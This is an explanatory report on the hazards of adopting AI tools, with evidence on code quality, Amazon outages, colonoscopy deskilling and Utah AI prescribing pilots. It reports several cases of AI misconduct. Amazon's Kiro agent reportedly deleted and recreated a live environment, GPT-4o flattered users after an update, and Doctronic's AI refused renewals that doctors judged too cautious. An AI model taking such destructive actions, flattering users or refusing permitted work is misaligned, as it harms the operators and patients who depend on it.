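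The share of changes that were later reverted fell slightly. Programmers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but note that their measures miss incidents and slower damage to the code. For example, a team that repairs a fault with a new change never records a revert. Reverts also depend on someone noticing the fault, and fewer people were reading the code.

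The revert rate stayed flat, but the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes, so the number of failures could still have risen. If 1 change in 100 causes an incident, customers experience 10 incidents a month at 1,000 changes and 31 at 3,100. The formula for excess harm on the hospital ward would show no excess here because it compares rates. That made sense on the ward, where software does not change how many medicines patients need. Here the AI tool increases the number of changes, so a company should also track incidents per month or per customer.

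This company may also have been better placed than most. It had no limit on its AI spending and many new code projects, and AI tools automatically checked most of its changes. Faros' customers merged more changes without review by a person or an AI. That could explain why their results look worse, but one study counted reverts and the other counted incidents, so the results may not conflict.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

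The number of code changes at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. Almost all the extra reviews were therefore approvals without comment, which don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

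A small increase in work can cause long delays if reviewers are already busy. In a simple model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and reviewers work at a steady average pace:

Average days from submission to the end of review = 1 ÷ (changes reviewers can handle per day − changes arriving per day)

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, a change takes half a day on average to get through review. If arrivals rise by 16% to about 9.3, it takes about 1.4 days, nearly three times as long. Faros similarly found that merged changes per developer rose by 16.2%, while the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%. If arrivals reach 10 a day, the queue grows without limit, and the team has to review less carefully, find more reviewers or write fewer changes.

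When reviewers are short of time, they stop reading carefully before they cut anything else. A nurse, for example, might stop rereading charts when new software makes each task slower. Output figures improve when reviewers hurry, so they don't show the drop in careful reading.

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its quality controls after the increase and changed its testing and rollback capacity. Individual incidents, such as the Amazon outages that news reports have linked to AI coding tools, show what can go wrong but cannot establish an incident rate.

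### Open-source projects that adopted coding agents

Open-source project histories are public, so researchers can compare changes made by people with changes made by *coding agents*, AI tools that edit code and submit changes themselves. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed changes merged between December 2024 and July 2025 for 90 days.

| Who wrote the change | Share reverted within 90 days |
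|---|---|
| People | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain, and they differed in opposite directions, which an average for all "AI code" would hide. The ranking may not apply much to today's tools, which are much newer than the ones in the study. People may also have given some agents easier tasks than others.

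The revert counts are also approximate. Kraishan looked for later edits with revert-style messages in the file each change had altered most. In a busy file, some of those edits may have undone someone else's work. This would raise the figures for every group, but more for groups that worked on busier files.

Reverts within 90 days also miss damage that builds up slowly. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. The number of saved edits rose by 28% to 38%. In projects whose first AI tool was an agent, *cognitive complexity*, which estimates how hard code is for a person to follow, also rose. The increase was 53% in projects with no written instructions for their AI tools stored alongside the code, and 27% in projects that had them.

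The instructions may not be the reason the code is simpler, because careful teams are more likely both to write instructions and to keep their code simple. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the link as a hypothesis to test, and complexity rose in both groups. They also describe an earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. In those projects, the gain in speed faded, but a 30% increase in automatic code warnings and a 41% increase in complexity persisted. These increases are not incidents, but complex code makes later changes harder to get right.

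### What a simulation adds

Alenezi built a computer model of software teams that write, review, test and release code. In one experiment, 5,000 simulated teams adopted AI at different times or never. Alenezi also simulated each adopting team without AI to measure the true effect, which was an average increase of 4.14 percentage points in the change failure rate. A simple before-and-after comparison of the adopting teams gave 4.53 points, about 9% too high, because defects were slowly becoming more common in all teams and the comparison included that increase in AI's effect.

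The size of this error depends on the trend Alenezi assumed. If defects had been declining for other reasons, the same comparison would have understated the effect. An error of 9% would be far too small to explain Faros' result, although real companies may have changed much more in two years than the simulated ones.

The model also shows how a team can look safer while having nearly as many failures. When agents took over testing, releases and repairs in a weak simulated team, its change failure rate fell from 23.5% to 16.7%, but its failures per week fell only from 0.85 to 0.81. The rate fell more because the team was releasing smaller batches more often, which spread the failures over more releases.

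DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a company. DORA describes AI as an amplifier of existing strengths and weaknesses, while Faros found that quality deteriorated in well-run organizations as well. In Alenezi's model, AI-written code raised the weak team's change failure rate from 23.5% to 31.4% and the strong team's from 1.8% to 3.2%. The weak team's rate rose more in percentage points, but the strong team's rose more proportionally. DORA and Faros could therefore be describing the same pattern on different scales. Alenezi estimates that checking this would take about 400 real teams, while detecting an average rise of four points over a year would take about 50.

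### Evidence from outside software

All these studies concern code, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to other work. In clinics, for example, AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. A doctor who signs after a quick glance resembles a programmer who approves a change without comment. But clinical records have no equivalent of an automatic revert, and a wrong dose may go unnoticed until another doctor acts on it.

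A fair comparison would have reviewers check a random sample of notes against recordings of the consultations, before and after the clinic adopts the tool. They would need to count omissions as well as false statements, since doctors also leave things out of notes they write themselves. Time saved and doctors' satisfaction don't measure these errors. A study of colonoscopies compared doctors' results before and after their clinics introduced AI, but it measured how well they worked without the tool. None of the software studies shows whether errors in notes, legal documents or benefit decisions rise when staff start using AI, or by how much.

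### A temporary spike or a lasting rise

The best sign of recovery comes from Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), a newsletter article from CircleCI, which sells automated software testing. Based on more than 22 million runs of automatic checks from August 2026, it reports that the success rate on teams' main shared code had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were fixing broken shared code sooner. This is consistent with a transition spike coming to an end. But these checks mostly catch faults before they reach customers, so a higher success rate does not show that incidents have fallen.

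Other evidence is mixed. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*, from another company that sells engineering measurement, describes change failure rates as more volatile, with many organizations moving by three percentage points in either direction against an industry benchmark of 4%. If some companies are getting much better and others much worse, a stable average is a poor guide to any one of them. The lasting increases in complexity suggest a continuing risk, while the flat revert rate at He and colleagues' company shows no sign of a spike. Failure rates in Alenezi's simulation did not recover within 28 weeks, mainly because it was built on the assumptions that teams learn slowly and that half of the extra risk is permanent.

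To explain any rise in incidents after AI adoption, researchers would need monthly incident counts for the same teams, starting well before adoption, with a fixed definition of an incident and a record of which change caused each one. They would then compare teams by months since adoption instead of by calendar date. A rise caused by the transition would fade after the first months. A rise caused by defects in the tools or in how teams use them would persist, and one caused by growing complexity would increase further after a year or more.

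Comparing teams that adopted AI at different times would help show whether extra incidents fall because teams learn or because the tools improve. If teams that adopted AI in 2026 have fewer extra incidents in their third month than teams that adopted it in 2024 had in theirs, the tools or the advice on using them have probably improved. If every group has fewer extra incidents the longer it uses AI, practice is a likelier explanation.

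Such a study gets harder to run as more people adopt AI, because fewer teams remain for comparison. TechTarget reports that 90% of developers in DORA's 2025 survey used AI, up from 76% a year earlier. At the company He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers were working without AI after the last model release in the study. Companies can still randomize the order in which their teams receive a new agent, as the Australian children's hospital did with its wards, and use incidents in the waiting teams as a comparison.

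## How AI tools differ from earlier automation during a changeover

There is little incident data on AI tools, so the earlier cases in hospitals, banks and cockpits remain the best guide to much of what could go wrong. For the most part, staff in those cases started using the new tool on a known date, the tool changed little while they learned it, it acted within limits its designers had set, and staff could still do the work without it. Where one of these conditions does not hold for an AI tool, the lessons that depend on it apply less well.

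### Staff who start before the organization does

Anyone with a phone can paste work into a chatbot, so many offices start using AI without a formal launch. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 76% used AI tools they had found for themselves, while only 21% had clear guidelines for their own role. A year earlier, the market research firm IDC (2025) found that 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work and 23% used tools from their employer. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that in Lenovo's survey of 6,000 people at larger employers, up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department. The surveys asked different questions, so the figures aren't comparable, but in all three, this kind of use wasn't limited to a few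 enthusiasts.

If staff use AI before its official launch, the "before" measurement already includes some of its effect. Suppose an insurance office makes 5 errors per 100 letters without AI and 8 per 100 while staff are learning to use it. If staff already write 40% of the letters with private chatbots, the office will measure 6.2 errors per 100 before the launch. When everyone switches, the rate rises to 8, and the office sees an increase of 1.8 instead of the true 3. If AI reduced errors, the office would also underestimate the benefit.

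Workers may keep using the old method after an AI tool officially launches. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees by WalkMe, which sells software for getting staff to use digital tools, 54% of workers said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand (Fortune, 2026). An office could therefore mix AI and manual work both before and after its launch, with no record of who used which method.

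Staff brought their own spreadsheets and phones to work long before chatbots, so unofficial use of AI tools is partly an old problem on a larger scale. It mostly involves tools that draft text. An AI tool that makes changes in the organization's own systems needs an account and permissions, which somebody has to grant on a particular day, so the organization can still count incidents before and after. Amazon, for example, launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025 and set a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

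### Model updates as repeated changeovers

The transition window closes only after error rates have settled, which is less likely if the supplier keeps changing the tool. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which a person would ignore but a computer could not run. A company that fed the answers straight into its own software would have had a new failure without changing anything itself. The tests covered only a few narrow tasks, and the June version did better on some others.

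In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said its routine tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Repeated updates can change whether a new tool's later benefits make up for its early errors. On the hypothetical hospital ward, monthly errors rose from 50 to 90, returned to 50 by the third month, and then settled at 30. In the worst case, a new version would arrive every three months and staff would have to start over each time. Errors would return to 90 just as they reached 50, and the ward would never have a month with fewer errors than it had with paper. If each update only raised errors from 30 to 45 for one month, the ward would still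 prevent 45 errors a quarter compared with paper.

Earlier tools, including cockpit displays, also changed after they went live. But a hospital can usually test a new version of conventional software on a separate copy and choose when to install it, whereas a change to an online AI service may reach every user overnight. Suppliers do let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time while they test the next one. Suppliers eventually retire the old version, however, so customers can postpone the changeover but not avoid it. An error rate measured on one version is only a rough guide to the next, which may be better or worse.

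### The Cost Explorer interruption

An agent that works through an employee's account can do whatever that employee can do. Organizations often give employees broader permissions than they need and rely on them not to use most of those permissions.

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed the AI agent Kiro to make. According to GeekWire, these sources said Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called this and another outage "small but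 entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. According to Engadget, the company also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, that the employee had "broader permissions than expected", and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon.

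In both accounts, the agent was involved and the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but the changeover caused the failure only if it would not have happened under the old way of working. Suppose an engineer wrongly deletes a live system once in 100,000 changes and an agent does so once in 10,000. The same excess permissions would then be ten times as dangerous when given to the agent. If the two rates are equal, the involvement of AI was a coincidence. Neither Amazon nor its critics have published the actual rates.

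The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that the agent, Kiro, normally needs approval from two people before its changes take effect, but that it had its operator's permissions, which an error had made too broad. After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That is a sensible response whether the agent or the employees were at fault, because it limits what one person or one agent can do alone. Knight Capital's order router, which involved no AI, needed a similar limit.

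### Old documents and the March 2026 outages

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relates a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, acknowledged in a note that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI.

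NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, gives figures for two of the incidents:

| Date | Reported trigger | Lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Partly Amazon's AI assistant, Q | 120,000 |
| March 5 | A change made without the formal approval process | 6.3 million |

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

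The figures support Amazon on the main point. Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders in the March 5 outage, reportedly triggered by a skipped approval, as in the one linked to Q. However, "unrelated to AI" is too strong for the wiki incident, because bad advice started the error and a missing limit let it spread.

The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about what Amazon changed afterward. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports the Financial Times' account that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and Amazon's denial. NDTV describes a 90-day program that required two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical systems. If that rule applied whether or not engineers used AI, Amazon could have tightened its reviews and still been right to deny a special rule for AI.

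The wiki incident shows a hazard that barely appears in the earlier cases. An experienced engineer knows which pages are out of date, or knows whom to ask. This unwritten knowledge is an informal check, like the clerk's glance at an X-ray form. An agent that searches the wiki has only the pages. Dates help, but the newest document is not always the right one, as Columbia Gas's staff found with their old books.

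A new employee could have followed the same outdated page, so part of Amazon's "any tool" defense applies here too. But the employee would have seen the page itself, including its date and perhaps a reference to a system that no longer exists. An engineer who reads only an AI tool's summary may see none of that, and the tool can give the same wrong advice to many teams. More capable agents may get better at spotting contradictions between pages, but they still won't have information that nobody recorded.

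An AI agent that searches a wiki can revive instructions that staff stopped using years ago, much as a reused flag restarted Knight Capital's abandoned code. Old documents are therefore part of the legacy system and can prolong the transition.

### Doctors working without AI after getting used to it

The usual fallback for an AI tool is a person doing the task unaided. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills they do not use, and a study from Poland suggests that with AI this loss might appear within months.

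*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centers that introduced AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. The centers were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues measured the *adenoma detection rate* in the procedures without AI. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

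In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

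Other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers filled the free slots from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths, whether or not AI had affected their skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this.

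The results on days with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If AI helps at all, that suggests something else had lowered detection for everyone, such as a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that exposure to AI may have made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, and that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may therefore have exaggerated its benefit.

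Detection by the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the drop among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance. Detection fell most at the centers that had the highest rates beforehand, which can happen by chance because unusually high rates tend to move back toward the average.

The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how AI changes human work, notes that this fall was not significant and finds that hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This criticism is weaker than it looks. The number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient than the detection rate does, so a fall of the same size is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas did stay flat, but there were few of them.

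*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
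|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days with the AI off) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse once the AI was gone. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as Poland's can't be ruled out. The studies also tested different conditions. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, but a sudden outage would affect doctors who had used the tool the day before, which is closer to the Polish situation.

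Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one hospital with AI in half its rooms. Outside medicine, however, Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found in randomized trials with 1,222 people that those who had used AI for tasks such as mathematics and reading did worse without it and gave up more often. Randomization makes this good evidence that AI use caused these effects, but such exercises are very different from decades of practice at one procedure.

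Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Patients are no better off either way during an outage, but the remedy differs, because a habit might return after a few days and a lost skill needs practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong, and recommend regular practice without it. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

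Some loss of skill without the AI might be worth accepting. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection improved among doctors of every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, 42 of which were randomly selected to receive AI. Suppose AI raises detection by 3 percentage points when it is on, and getting used to it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Overall detection still rises if the AI is off less than a third of the time. The calculation is less favorable for tasks in which the few hours without the tool are also the most dangerous.

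### Where AI could make a changeover safer

Shadow mode should take much less staff time with AI than double entry, which took staff on the invented ward about 33 hours for 1,000 orders. An AI tool can read the orders that staff have already typed. If it disagrees with 3% of them and each disagreement takes five minutes to check, staff spend two and a half hours on the comparison. Shadow mode still doesn't show how carefully doctors will check the tool's suggestions once they rely on them. It also doesn't fully test an agent that takes many steps in a row, because the agent's first action never changes what it encounters next.

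An organization can also withdraw some AI tools almost instantly if they only give advice. The Polish centers switched theirs on and off by date without moving any patient records, which a hospital could not do with its prescribing software. Switching off the agent Kiro, however, would not have restored the environment it had deleted, so an organization that uses agents needs a way to undo their work as well as stop them.

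AI could also do testing that earlier organizations lacked the time or patience for. An agent could have placed the many test orders that would have exposed Spokane's unknown queue. An agent would have helped TSB less, because the bank dropped its most complete test partly to keep cash machines online.

AI could help move data mainly where the old records are free text, such as allergies in a doctor's notes. An ordinary program can compare drug codes exactly and more cheaply. If an AI tool misread one in 1,000 of the 250,000 patient records it transferred, 250 people would have wrong information, and staff would need to check a sample against the originals to find the problem. Having the model check its own transfer is a weaker safeguard, because it may misread the same handwriting or abbreviation twice. After its March outages, Amazon planned to combine AI-based safeguards with conventional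 rule-based ones, which are less likely to miss the same errors.

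## Planning the changeover to an AI tool

A hypothetical clinic has 12 doctors who together write about 4,000 prescriptions a month, or 200 each working day, in ordinary prescribing software. It has bought an AI tool that drafts prescriptions from a doctor's notes after a consultation. The doctor can sign the draft, edit it, or reject it and type a new one. This changeover is easier than most because the old way of working stays available. Patients can still be harmed if a doctor signs a wrong draft without reading it closely, or if the tool copies an outdated dose from an old record.

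### Before go-live

The clinic first measures its current rate of prescription errors, because without that figure it could not tell a real rise in errors during the changeover from a rise in reporting. A pharmacist reviews a random sample of recent prescriptions and counts the errors with at least moderate potential for harm. The evidence for this step is strong. A cruder count would have missed the 62% rise in dangerous errors at the Australian children's hospital.

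If 20 prescriptions per 1,000 contain such an error, the pharmacist needs to review about 2,600 from before the launch and 2,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 62% rise. At a minute each, reviewing them takes about 43 hours per period. The prescriptions are already electronic, so she can use last month's records for the "before" review without delaying the launch. She should also ask which doctors already use private chatbots, since their earlier prescriptions don't show the error rate without AI.

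Next, the clinic looks for checks that nobody wrote down. Typing a prescription gives a doctor a few seconds to think about the dose, which the doctor loses when the draft is already finished. A similar concern came up in Utah, where Doctronic runs a state-approved pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that each refill is also a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds that the AI has to ask about side effects and check allergies and drug interactions at every renewal. This keeps the questions a doctor would ask but misses what a doctor might notice without asking. Spokane's lost orders and the Therac-25 overdoses are strong evidence that losing such a check can injure people. There is much less evidence on how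 many of these checks staff find by listing them in advance.

The clinic then traces every way an old record can reach the tool, including doctors' saved shortcuts and outdated dosing guides. Suppose a doctor phones the pharmacy to halve a patient's dose but never updates the software. At the next visit she would remember the call, but the tool would draft the old dose. This is a hybrid-specific failure. The Knight Capital and Merrimack Valley investigations leave little doubt that leftovers of this kind can cause disasters, but they don't establish how often. It can also be dangerous if the tool can't reach a record it needs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic's pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which may list a drug that the patient forgot to mention.

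The last step before go-live is shadow mode, which guards against defects in the tool. Doctors prescribe as usual while the tool writes drafts they don't see, and the pharmacist reviews the cases where the draft and the prescription differ. The evidence for shadow mode is indirect. TSB's untested load balancer shows the harm a skipped test can cause, but not how many defects shadow mode would catch.

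Hiding the drafts matters because a doctor who sees a finished answer may be swayed by it. Reviewers' opinions also vary. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months. After a second doctor reviewed the rest, the share that at least one doctor had found appropriate rose to 97%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. A clinic that wants a pass mark of 95% therefore has to decide, before it sees any results, who will judge the drafts.

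Doctronic's AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and the doctors thought 31% of those refusals were too cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The extra approvals would be borderline cases, which the earlier record of approvals does not cover, so the clinic should treat a retuned tool as a new one and repeat the shadow test.

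### How many clean cases are enough

The clinic can compare rates for errors as common as 20 per 1,000. Rare and serious errors, such as a tenfold overdose, are harder to judge because none may occur during shadow mode even if the true rate is above zero.

If the tool makes such an error with probability p, the chance that n cases in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The calculation looks for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

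(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, when p is small

By the *rule of three*, if n cases pass with no incidents, the true incident rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. To exclude a rate above 2 per 1,000, the clinic needs 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 cases without an incident. It writes that many prescriptions in under eight working days. If the tool disagrees with the doctors on 3% of them, the pharmacist has 45 disagreements to review.

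A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the clinic would then need nearly 2,400 cases to rule out the same rate. The rule also requires reviewers to catch every incident. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Later patients must also resemble those in the test, so 1,500 summer prescriptions for adults are a poor guide to children with winter infections.

### Utah's acne pilot

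Real rollouts often rely on far fewer cases. In fall 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from preapproved treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a sample.

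Published accounts of the Utah pilot differ on how doctors review the prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval by one doctor in the first stage, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, describes independent approval by two doctors, then reviews at least weekly, then a 10% sample each month. If reviews are weekly, a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before a doctor looks at the case.

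The company says it needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to move to the next stage. The table applies the rule of three to this pilot and to another in Utah, where the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's stages as 250 requests that a doctor reviews beforehand and 1,000 that a doctor reviews afterward. The last column gives the chance of seeing no incident with a tool that seriously harms 2 patients per 1,000.

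| Test | Clean cases | Excludes a rate above | Chance that a 2-per-1,000 tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, after the first stage | 100 | 3% | 82% |
| Legion, after the first stage | 250 | 1.2% | 61% |
| Nolla, at the 500th patient | 500 | 0.6% | 37% |
| Legion, after both stages | 1,250 | 0.24% | 8% |
| The invented clinic's shadow test | 1,500 | 0.2% | 5% |

Nolla's numbers are easier to defend because the stakes are low. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. For blood thinners, a test that cannot rule out serious harm to 1 patient in 200 would be far too weak.

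The agreement target is also loose with so few prescriptions. If doctors disagree with 5 of the first 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 11%. Legion has stricter targets of more than 98% agreement for its first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000.

Evidence builds up slowly in the final stage. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor checks 10% of them, a month with no errors found rules out only an error rate above 3% for that month. A doctor will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which is a better way to find rare harm if patients report it.

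*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that in Doctronic's pilot a doctor has to verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Counting by class keeps a good record on blood pressure pills from hiding a bad one on antidepressants, but even 250 renewals without an error would rule out only error rates above 1.2% for that class. The clinic could similarly count children's prescriptions separately.

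### Permission to start, as chemical plants give it

Before the tool goes live, somebody has to decide that the preparation is complete. The chemical industry has a formal procedure for this, which it developed partly because of accidents like the one at Flixborough, England, in 1974. The plant's staff had removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe, without calculating the forces on it. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

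Under *management of change*, a plant reviews any change other than a like-for-like replacement before making it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required this since 1992 as part of its rules on dangerous chemicals. The plant must record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, the new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who authorized it. Before bringing in the chemicals, staff carry out a *pre-startup safety review* to confirm that the equipment matches its design, that operating and emergency procedures exist, and that the operators are trained.

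Process safety incidents at chemical plants are five times as frequent during start-up as in normal operation, according to an industry estimate cited by the US Chemical Safety Board. In March 2005, 15 people died at BP's Texas City refinery when workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tower. The Board found that managers had not carried out the pre-startup review that BP's procedures required.

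The comparison with a clinic is imperfect, because a plant's operators already know the equipment they restart, while the clinic's doctors are new to their tool. It is easier to show that skipping management of change can kill people than to show how many accidents it prevents, because the US government introduced it together with other rules.

Two of its practices transfer easily. The first is to give every temporary arrangement an end date, which would have helped with Columbia Gas's unfinished main. The second is to exempt only like-for-like replacements from review. A supplier's new version of an AI model doesn't qualify, even if it has the same name and screen, so each update should go back through the review.

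The medical director signs the clinic's form only when the baseline exists, each lost check on the list has a replacement, the 1,500 shadow cases are clean, and the staff have practiced working without the tool. The pharmacist also signs, and either can refuse.

### The first weeks

Three doctors start using the tool on a Monday, and the other nine start two weeks later if the results are good enough. A short staged rollout suits this clinic because doctors with and without the tool use the same software, so having both groups at once adds few errors.

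The clinic books fewer appointments in the first month so that doctors have time to read the drafts. If reading a draft properly takes 30 seconds, 200 drafts a day take 100 minutes, and doctors who don't have that time will read faster. The evidence for this step is moderate. Reviewers at the software company that tripled its code changes let more of them through without comment, but nobody has measured how many errors extra staff time prevents in a clinic.

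The clinic also keeps some prescriptions away from the tool. Legion's AI must hand a patient over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. For the same reason, the clinic excludes blood thinners and children's doses at first. It labels each AI-drafted prescription so that the pharmacy can double-check it. Utah requires such a label on Doctronic's renewals, according to Drug Topics (2026).

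#### A way to report problems that gets answers

Staff at the VA hospital in Spokane reported problems with the new record system by filing tickets with Cerner, the supplier, and many concluded that this was pointless. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Ticket Process Concerns and Underlying Factors Contributing to Deficiencies* (2022) examined 221 tickets about medication problems from the first five months. Cerner had closed 77% of them and canceled another 9%, and a third of the closed tickets had no documented resolution. Under the contract, a ticket was completely resolved only when VA confirmed the fix.

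One user filed five tickets asking for an alert when a referral changed status. Cerner closed or canceled all five, noting on one in February that improvements due in July would address the issue. A VA leader who analyzed 621 change requests found that 23% had been open for more than 30 days and that Cerner had canceled almost a third.

An internal VA review reported that after 90 days, employees in every department had "given up" on tickets and were trying to find their own workarounds. Some turned to the hospital's system for reporting dangers to patients, where people did read the reports.

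The inspectors chose these tickets because they matched complaints, so the percentages don't describe all 38,700 tickets that staff filed. Among 210 tickets about coordinating care, only 1% were closed without a documented resolution. The link between unanswered reports and workarounds is still well supported, because it appears in both the tickets and the staff's accounts. The inspectors did not measure how many patients the workarounds harmed.

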